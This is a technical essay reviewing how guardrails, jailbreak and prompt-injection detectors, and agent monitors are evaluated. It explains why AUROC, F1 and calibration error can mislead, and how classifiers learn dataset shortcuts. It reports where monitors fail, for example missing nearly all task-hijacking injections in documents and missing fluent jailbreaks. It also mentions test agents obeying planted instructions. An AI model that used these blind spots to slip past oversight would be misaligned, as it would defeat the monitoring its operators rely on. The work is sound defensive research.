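AUROC averages the share of harmful prompts caught over all FPRs, so if a company can accept an FPR of at most 1%, only a hundredth of that range is relevant to it. Suppose one classifier scores every harmful prompt above 98% of benign prompts but below the remaining 2%. Its AUROC is 0.98, but it catches nothing at an FPR of 1%. A second classifier scores 70% of harmful prompts above every benign one and scores the other 30% no differently from benign prompts. Its AUROC is only 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so a team that selected by AUROC would release the first classifier, even though the second catches about 70% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%.

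Something similar happened when Tehabsim and colleagues compared jailbreak detectors on the Llama 2 model. MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935 over twelve families of jailbreaks. A much cruder detector, which flags text that is improbable under a language model, had 0.574, barely better than chance. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the crude detector caught 17% of the jailbreaks on average and MTK caught 12.5%. The crude detector caught nearly all the jailbreaks in a few families that contain strange strings of characters, and almost none of the fluent ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MTK caught 57% and the crude detector 25%, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms are acceptable.

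The TPR can also jump within a narrow range of FPRs. For one family of jailbreaks, MTK's AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.942. It caught 11% of the prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The higher FPR means flagging eleven more of the 500 benign prompts. The jailbreaks in this family are variations on a single request, so they receive similar scores and cross the threshold almost together. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 16 combinations of detector and model at the 5% FPR budget. In 11 of them, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for that family.

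### An audit of monitors for agents

Gao examined the same problem for probes that warn of trouble before a model or agent acts. In each of four settings, Gao built one monitor from the visible text, one from the model's activations and a joint one from both, then set thresholds on separate calibration cases using the order-statistic bound at 95% confidence. Before analysing results at these thresholds, Gao decided that a useful monitor should have a TPR of at least 80% at both a 5% and a 10% budget. None of the monitors met this standard. The table gives the results for the joint monitors.

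| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | TPR, 5% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

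In the AgentDojo setting, an agent built on the Qwen2.5-7B model reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction. Just afterwards, the monitor scores the agent's state to predict whether the agent will carry out the instruction. Gao ran up to ten attempts at each case. The test had 38 cases with at least one unsafe attempt and 75 with at least one safe attempt, and many cases had both.

One monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, reached an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold locked for 5% false alarms. Part of this gap arises because AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, whereas the threshold must limit false alarms over all the safe attempts in a case. Other monitors exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget. The earlier example of 14 false alarms in 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%, came from an activation monitor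 in this test that reads only the last token. The text and joint monitors both had false-alarm rates of 20.0%.

Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because it had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 set in advance. The monitor missed all 38, and two more cases would hardly have changed the conclusion. A monitor with a true detection rate above about 9% would miss 38 independent cases in a row less than 2.5% of the time. The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, since it covers one agent model and one type of attack, with few cases in some task areas.

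Activations did help in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text monitor raised the TPR from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, but the gain on the remaining requests was similar, from 62% to 71%.

On the refusal data, a monitor also became more useful while its AUROC fell. Gao retrained the activation monitor to rank well only where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% FPR budget rose from 78% to 81% and its realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have rejected the better monitor. However, Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%. The experiment shows that AUROC and TPR at a fixed budget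 can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a better way to train monitors.

### False alarms per step and per task

An FPR also depends on what counts as one case. False alarms build up over the steps of a single attempt just as they do over repeated attempts at a task. If a guardrail checks every step with a false-alarm probability $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

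$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a guardrail has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. A company could therefore give its agent longer tasks and see no change in the per-step rate, while its users were interrupted in far more of them. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the guardrail would need an FPR of about 0.5% per step.

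The false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task, because steps in one task are seldom independent. If an unusual but harmless document triggers the guardrail, it may do so at every step of a ten-step task, and those ten alarms interrupt only one task. Depending on how the alarms are spread across tasks, a 5% rate per step could mean false alarms in anywhere from 5% to 50% of ten-step tasks.

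*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports how far false alarms can accumulate when language models monitor another model's reasoning and judge it after every step. It counted a piece of reasoning as flagged if the monitor objected to any step. The share of sound reasoning flagged ranged from 3% for Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Monitors that read the whole text at once did slightly better on average, but they had the advantage of seeing how the reasoning ended.

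A designer can avoid the problem by defining the false-alarm rate for the whole task from the start. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. *E-valuator* (2025), like Gao, sets the threshold using the highest score in each calibration task, which keeps the false-alarm rate within budget even when tasks differ in length. The drawback is a stricter threshold. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results for a single attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 when each case had ten attempts. The two groups of unsafe cases differ, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole drop.

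### F1 and the share of harmful cases

One of the two parts of F1 is precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, which depends on how common harm is. If a fraction $\pi$ of cases are harmful,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

A guardrail with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94 on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful. Where one case in a thousand is harmful, the same guardrail at the same threshold has a precision of 8.3% and an F1 of 0.15. Both precision figures are correct, but a company that reads only the first would not expect eleven of every twelve alarms to be false.

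A team that chooses its threshold by F1 also carries the benchmark's share of harmful cases into the guardrail. The reason is easiest to see if F1 is written with counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{harmful cases caught}}{\text{cases flagged} + \text{harmful cases}}$$

Suppose the team flags one more prompt, which has probability $p$ of being harmful. On average this adds $2p$ to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. The team therefore maximises F1 by flagging every prompt whose probability of being harmful is at least half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this result, along with a version for scores that aren't probabilities. It also shows that if a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximises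 F1.

The probabilities in this rule depend on the benchmark's share of harmful prompts. A prompt with a 47% chance of being harmful when half of all prompts are harmful has a chance of less than 0.1% when one in a thousand is. The chatbot from the earlier example receives 100,000 benign and 100 harmful prompts a day. Scores for benign prompts have a mean of 0 and scores for harmful prompts a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the threshold with the highest F1 for three mixes of prompts, and what would happen to a day's traffic at each threshold.

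| Harmful share of the tuning data | Threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms a day | Harmful prompts caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.46 | 7.3% | 94% | 7,300 | 94 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.12 | 1.7% | 81% | 1,700 | 81 |
| About 1 in 1,000 | 3.35 | 0.04% | 36% | 40 | 36 |

On the balanced benchmark, a threshold of 1.46 gives an F1 of 0.93, while the threshold that meets a 1% false-alarm budget gives 0.85. A team that tuned by F1 would therefore move away from the budget, raising seven times as many false alarms to catch 19 more harmful prompts. On realistic traffic, tuning by F1 would instead make the company miss nearly two thirds of the harm. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) derives the general result that the threshold that maximises F1 moves towards the top of the score range as the harmful class becomes rarer. A company that cares a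 great deal about rare harms would probably not want that threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads). As is usual for such detectors, they chose each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data. In their data, 51% of the validation prompts were attacks. Their best type of detector reached an average F1 of 0.988 on held-out data, with a false positive rate of about 1.2%. They calculate that with one attack per 999 benign prompts, its precision would be 7.0%, and that of the second-best type would be 3.8%.

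The thresholds chosen for the best detector ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training seeds. F1 was almost flat over this range, so small differences between training runs decided the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector also flagged 31% of benign prompts on security-related topics. Shire and Kim took these prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, and selected them by topic to provoke false alarms, so the figure doesn't estimate what ordinary users would experience. Despite the high F1, the classifier itself was at fault. A different threshold would not have helped much, since in one training run about a third of the difficult benign prompts scored above 0.9.

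F1 on balanced data can also rank monitors in the wrong order. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict from an agent's early steps whether it will end up doing something unethical, and half of its 1,000 cases are unethical. Two small models scored an F1 of 0.667, which a monitor would get by flagging everything, and still beat GPT-4o's 0.613. Near the top, Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. When *PreAct-Bench* recalculated precision for a harmful share of 8%, its estimate of the rate among real user requests, Gemma3-27B fell to 35% while GPT-5.4 stayed at 100%. GPT-5.4 misses 31% of unethical cases and Gemma3-27B only 14%, but with an 8% harmful share, GPT-5.4's F1 would be about 0.82 and Gemma3-27B's about 0.50.

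When a test set has a realistic proportion of harmful content, a few cases can change the result a lot. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes two evaluations of one guardrail on 945 chatbot replies, of which 6.5% were harmful. The second had fifteen more false positives and one more miss, which lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

### Calibration error and confident misses

Some guardrails output a probability instead of an arbitrary score, and an application may treat a very low probability as evidence that a prompt is safe. Such a guardrail is calibrated if, among the prompts it scores at 0.2, about 20% are harmful. (This use of the word has nothing to do with the calibration set on which a designer chooses a threshold.) The usual test sorts prompts into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the true share of harmful prompts in each bin:

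$$\text{pooled error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{mean score}_b - \text{harmful share}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of prompts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, and the guardrail gives 40 attacks a score of 0.999 and everything else, including the other 60 attacks, a score of 0.001. It misses 60% of attacks and scores each of those as almost certainly safe. The low bin contains 9,960 prompts, of which 0.6% are attacks, so the gap between the score and the actual share of attacks is only half a percentage point. The pooled error is about 0.005, which looks excellent. If the tester adds 90,000 benign prompts that also score 0.001, the error falls to 0.0004, although the guardrail hasn't changed.

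A missed attack raises the harmful share of its bin of $n_b$ prompts by $1/n_b$. The bin has a weight of $n_b/N$, so the attack can add at most $1/N$ to the pooled error, and $m$ missed attacks can add at most $m/N$. This limit shrinks towards zero as benign prompts are added, however confidently the guardrail misclassified the attacks.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) states this bound and tests three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one public dataset, then kept it fixed across five test conditions. One condition is the original dataset, and another contains only benign prompts with words typical of attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, except in the last row, which shows false alarms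 on the benign-only set.

| Condition | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful content planted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents that take over the task | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Benign prompts with suspicious words (false alarms) | 46% | 19% | 13% |

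The miss rates range from 1% to 97%, but distribution shift can't explain all of them. The detectors missed more than half of the attacks even in the dataset used to set the threshold, and they did much better on the jailbreaks. Documents also triggered many false alarms. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of benign documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Both document conditions rely on a single source, and one of them has only 60 attacks.

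For harmful content in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled calibration error of 0.062, which Biswas says would pass a standard audit. On the attacks alone, where the correct score is always 1, the error was 0.907. The low pooled figure means very little because attacks made up only 60 of the 838 cases, so a detector that scored every case zero would have had a pooled error of 0.072.

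The error on attacks alone can mislead too. In the same test, the detector caught 78% of the attacks, more than either of the other two, because its threshold was only 0.004, so it flagged even attacks with very low scores. A high error on attacks also doesn't prove that a detector is miscalibrated in the usual sense. If 1% of prompts are attacks and a detector scores every prompt at 0.01, it is perfectly calibrated but useless as a guardrail, and its error on the attacks is 0.99. A high error on attacks matters mainly for applications that treat the score itself as a measure of safety.

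Biswas also reports "severity", the average confidence with which a detector passes the attacks it misses. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. These values are high largely because the thresholds are low. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.004 puts severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this floor but points out that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average.

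### What AUROC and F1 are still good for

AUROC does not depend on the share of harmful cases, which makes it easier to compare across datasets than F1 or precision. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as the main measure of how well a detector separates normal from abnormal cases. It separately reports errors at the threshold and the delay before an alarm.

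AUROC can also help a team decide whether to move the threshold or replace the classifier. Biswas tested a fourth detector, a general language model that answers whether a text contains an injection. For instructions that take over the task, its AUROC was 0.909, but at the frozen threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. Its scores had dropped but mostly kept their order, so a lower threshold would probably recover some of the missed attacks. On the same attacks, the three other detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63. When Biswas reset their thresholds to flag 1% of the benign documents, they missed 96% to 100% of the attacks. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a new threshold will work, as MTK's results on Llama 2 show, but a value near 0.5 is a good reason to examine the classifier before moving the threshold.

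F1 is reasonable for comparing guardrails on the same data if harm is about as common there as it will be in use, and if a missed attack is about as bad as a false alarm. Few companies would weight the two mistakes equally, as F1 does. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when harm is rare, but this too changes with the share of harmful cases, and it averages over many thresholds. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, cites an analysis that found neither this measure nor AUROC preferable in every case. The paper adds that neither shows how many false alarms doctors would have to handle. A company can work out the precision for its own traffic if a paper reports the TPR and FPR at a stated threshold, but not from an F1 score alone.

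## Do guardrails learn the benchmark instead of the harm?

A team with plenty of test cases and a sensible metric can still release a poor guardrail if the classifier has learned dataset shortcuts instead of how to recognize harm. Most guardrail benchmarks make these shortcuts easy to learn because they combine datasets that different people collected for different purposes, with examples that differ in length, layout, topic and tone.

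### How an email layout becomes evidence of safety

Suppose half of the benign cases in a company's training data are office emails, but only 1% of the harmful cases look like emails. If the layout is unrelated to the wording within each class, Bayes' rule gives the weight that the layout should have:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{wording, email})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{wording, email})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{wording})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{wording})} \times \frac{0.01}{0.50}$$

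An email layout therefore divides the odds of harm by 50. If a text's wording alone gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of harm (a probability of 95%), laying it out as an email lowers them to 0.4 to 1 (29%), and a guardrail that blocks at 50% lets it through. This adjustment is correct within the benchmark. In use, however, harmful texts may look like emails as often as benign ones do, in which case the layout carries no information and the probability of harm is still 95%.

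As with the Enron emails earlier, a random split can't reveal the mistake, because the layout predicts the label equally well in the training and test sets. Cross-validation has the same problem because it repeats the random split, so it only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

Some other common checks miss the problem too. In their evaluation of Gate AI, Goehausen and Sousa train a second classifier to tell training cases from test cases, and treat an AUROC near 0.5 as the sign of a good split. Any random split should pass this check, whether or not the datasets contain shortcuts. They also compare the detector's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels, get a result at chance level, and conclude that the detector isn't exploiting information that identifies individual cases. But any fixed list of predictions agrees with shuffled labels only by chance, even if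 the detector memorised the whole test set. Their practice of keeping near-identical prompts on the same side of the split is more useful because it stops a detector from scoring well on copies of its training data, although the detector could still exploit a layout shared by prompts on both sides.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes the shared layout as well, as long as testers also choose the classifier's settings without the left-out dataset. For each dataset, they train a new classifier on all the others and test it on the one left out. A dataset of harmful prompts yields only a TPR and a dataset of benign prompts only an FPR, so testers who want an AUROC usually pool the scores from all the classifiers. Goehausen and Sousa run this test on every release of their detector. The detector scored far below its average on ilion-bench when they left that dataset out, which they attribute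 to the dataset's role-playing format.

### Eighteen datasets and four models

The most detailed study of this kind for prompt classifiers is by Fomin, who combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The guardrails were probes, mostly logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, but 0.912 when the dataset used for testing was left out of training. The gaps were similar or larger for the other three models.

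| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With this many prompts, sampling error is negligible, but the pooled AUROC mixes two problems. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, so if one classifier gives low scores to everything, the pooled AUROC falls even if that classifier ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, which suggests that these shifts in scores were large. Some of the gap is therefore a threshold problem. The rest is poor ranking, since the AUROC within a single mixed dataset went as low as 0.655. A smaller bias slightly inflates the other models' leave-one-dataset-out results, because Fomin chose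 the layer for those models by its accuracy in that same test.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources for each. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
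| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

A new kind of harm in the left-out dataset could also lower the score, but it can't explain the result for Enron, whose emails are all benign. A probe trained with Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, compared with 17.4% for a probe trained without them. The benchmark's other main sources of email are LLMail, where every email carries an attack, and BIPIA, where 95% of cases do. A probe trained without Enron therefore probably treats an email layout as evidence of harm. Leaving a dataset out can create a misleading correlation as well as expose one. When it creates one, the test may underestimate how well a guardrail would work for a company with better-balanced training data. Fomin warns that the test can also overestimate performance if the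 datasets were all built in similar ways.

The gap also appears in datasets that contain both benign and harmful examples, so it can't come only from single-label datasets, where recognising the source reveals the label. Across five mixed datasets, Fomin found that cross-validation accuracy was 12.5 points higher than leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. This excludes BIPIA, which is almost entirely malicious. With BIPIA included, the gap is 41.1 points. A mixed dataset can still have its own shortcuts if its benign and harmful examples came from different sources.

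Fomin also left whole categories out of the training data. With no jailbreak datasets in training, the probe detected 69.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 70.8% when only the tested jailbreak dataset was missing. For injections hidden in documents and tool results, the figures were 61.6% and 62.3%. Training on one collection of jailbreaks apparently did very little to help the probe detect another. For plain harmful requests, detection fell from 71.1% when only the tested dataset was missing to 44.6% when both datasets were, so the two shared something the probe could use.

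### Do the probes use the shortcuts?

These gaps show that the probes depend on familiar datasets, but not which features they use. Fomin also tested a separate classifier that identifies which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the model's raw activations and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A prompt's dataset is therefore easy to identify from the activations, and a probe could use that information as a shortcut instead of detecting harm.

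To see whether the safety probe uses it, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on any one dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. If $r_j$ is near 1, no single dataset matters much to the feature's weight. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ is below one half. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

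The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama it was 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. The definition also counts some features as shortcuts that a good guardrail should have. Mosscap contributed more of the Llama shortcuts than any other dataset, and it is nearly the only source of attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though it responds to real harm. But every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt about a secret password, so a probe could do just as well by recognising that text.

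Removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to the remaining features carrying the same information, and therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The result is equally consistent with another cause.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included training the probe so that a second classifier can't distinguish the datasets, giving more weight to small datasets, balancing the classes, and deleting the shortcut features. The overall leave-one-dataset-out result changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy was removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. It raised detection on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered detection on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost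 nothing. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify harm, so removing the first damages the second. Fomin tried a limited range of settings, so a better version of one of these methods may still work.

Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The main result makes Fomin's own probes look worse, so it is hard to see commercial bias in it. The comparison with rival products deserves more caution. Fomin writes that the probes beat Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections at the same false positive rate (FPR), but the paper's table shows the reverse. At an FPR of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of them and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. The probe did beat Llama Guard at an FPR of 3.0%, catching 60.4% while Llama Guard caught 27.4%.

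### Public prompts and new prompts

A tester can also write prompts that no developer has seen, instead of leaving a dataset out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. The margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

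Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets contain different shares of benign prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Most models allow nearly all of the benign public prompts. A model that blocked nothing would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, so its accuracy would fall 31 points even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Young's overall figures for benign and harmful prompts are enough to calculate the share of harmful prompts each model caught in each set. The last column gives a range because the result depends on how many of the 10 new benign prompts the model judged correctly.

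| Model | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

(Young's list of sources adds up to 610 benign prompts, but the paper gives the total as 510. The calculation uses 510, which fits the other results.)

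The three strongest models did catch far less of the new harm. LlamaGuard-3-8B shows no clear fall, because its reported drop of 26 points comes from the mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also held steady, but it caught only about half of the harm, so it is hardly an example of good generalisation. It wrongly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts but was scored correct on just 49.9%, so for more than a third it presumably gave no verdict that Young's software could read.

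Young suggests that the stronger models overfitted the public benchmarks or had the benchmark prompts in their training data, and acknowledges that the experiment can't prove the prompts were in the training data. It can't prove overfitting either, because the new prompts are harder by design. Most public prompts state their harmful purpose openly. Young phrased the new ones as ordinary professional questions, chose styles that seemed likely to succeed, and describes them as requiring more understanding of context. A guardrail that had never been trained on a public benchmark might show the same fall.

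One comparison suggests that the new prompts' difficulty isn't the whole explanation. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught about 58% of the harmful public prompts, far fewer than Qwen3Guard, but it caught 47–55% of the new ones, more than Qwen3Guard did. If the new prompts were simply harder for every model, the order should have stayed the same. However, LlamaGuard-3-1B also wrongly flagged 36% of benign prompts, against 9% for Qwen3Guard, so it may catch more subtle harm only because it flags more prompts in general. Comparing the two at the same false positive rate would show whether this is the case.

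A proper control needs two guardrails that differ only in their training data. Let $A$ train with the public benchmark and $B$ without it, and measure both on old and new prompts. The effect of having trained on the benchmark is

$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

If guardrail $A$ falls from 90% to 40% and guardrail $B$ from 70% to 35%, the new prompts are much harder for both. $A$ lost 50 points and $B$ lost 35, so only 15 of the points $A$ lost come from its training data. A tester without a second guardrail can write new prompts by following the benchmark's original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. The tester can then ask people who don't know which prompts are new to confirm that the two sets are equally obvious.

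### Keeping the test fixed and changing the training data

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) published an experiment close to this control in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model by the same method on three datasets separately, and tested each version on all three. They wanted to show the merits of their method, which has the model generate arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before classifying it. The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, averaged over three training seeds.

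| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

All versions in a column are tested on the same prompts, so the prompts' difficulty and share of harmful cases cannot explain the differences in score. The version trained on the matching dataset scores highest in every column, by 4.9 to 15.7 points. The smallest gap is encouraging, because a guardrail trained only on AEGIS2.0 still scored 84.2 on WildGuardMix, well above LlamaGuard-3-8B's 76.8.

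Shortcuts don't explain all of this advantage. The datasets also differ in topic, size and what their makers chose to label. ToxicChat marks toxicity in real conversations with a chatbot, while AEGIS2.0 follows a broad list of safety risks. A prompt about drug doses could be flagged in one dataset but not the other, and a guardrail that learns its own dataset's rule is doing what its designers asked. Islam and colleagues' results show roughly how much performance drops on another dataset, but not how much of the drop comes from shortcuts and how much from disagreements over labels.

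### Detectors that companies can download

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked the same question about fifteen released prompt-injection detectors, and could sometimes trace the answer to their training data. Liu tested them on three benchmarks. In BIPIA, the attacks are hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the records and confirmations that software agents receive from their tools. Liu got benign examples by running the tool calls that solve each task with no attack present. The harmful examples are the outputs that changed when an attack was added to the data.

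Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark so that it flagged 1% of the benign cases. A badly placed threshold therefore can't explain a low result. For five of the detectors, the table shows the share of attacks each one caught.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
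| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard did best on BIPIA but was nearly useless on AgentDojo. Several others caught most of the AgentDojo attacks at the same false positive rate, so those attacks aren't unusually hard. Across all fifteen, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (1 would mean identical order). Even the rankings on the two agent benchmarks were only weakly correlated, at 0.28, so a company that chose a detector by its score on one of these benchmarks would learn little about how it does on the others.

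PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu later planted in τ-bench, though only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether they include the attack's wording. The comparison gives this conclusion only limited support, because just nine attack texts were absent from the training data and each appears many times in the test.

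Horizon-Labs is the study's best example of a detector that generalises. Liu searched its training sources for text from the benchmarks and found none, though a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks and caught 87.9% of attacks built from five further AgentDojo templates. Its training data included attacks in agent-style inputs, which fits Liu's explanation, as does its weaker result on BIPIA. Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers also report training it on agent inputs, but it caught only a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than two thirds, though Meta does not mention such training in its description of the detector.

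Benchmarks disagree partly about what counts as an attack. All the AgentDojo attacks are meant to make the agent take some action, such as sending money. Many of the BIPIA attacks only change how the model answers, for instance by making it reply in code. A detector built to prevent harmful actions could reasonably ignore those.

### Learning one policy by heart

Companies define harm differently, so many newer guardrails read a written policy along with each prompt. This is meant to let a company change its rules without training a new guardrail. But if every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text never helps predict the label, and the guardrail can learn to ignore it and overfit to that policy. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that existing guardrails trained on fixed safety categories struggle with custom rules.

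An ordinary test can easily miss a guardrail that ignores a policy change. Suppose a guardrail is right 95% of the time under the old policy, and the company adds a rule that changes the correct label for 2% of cases. If the guardrail ignores the new rule, its accuracy only falls to 93.2%, because 98% of the cases are unaffected. On the changed cases, it is right only 5% of the time, so testers need to report those cases separately.

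The usual remedy is to vary the policies during training. *DynaGuard* introduces a collection of 40,000 policies, each with simulated conversations that obey or break it, and tests the guardrail on human-written policies outside the range of the training set. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does the same for image guardrails. Its training data contain 1,908 groups in which the same image appears with one policy that should block it and another that should allow it. A guardrail that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times and get exactly half of these cases right. The training set also includes reworded versions of each policy, to stop the guardrail from recognising a policy by its phrasing.

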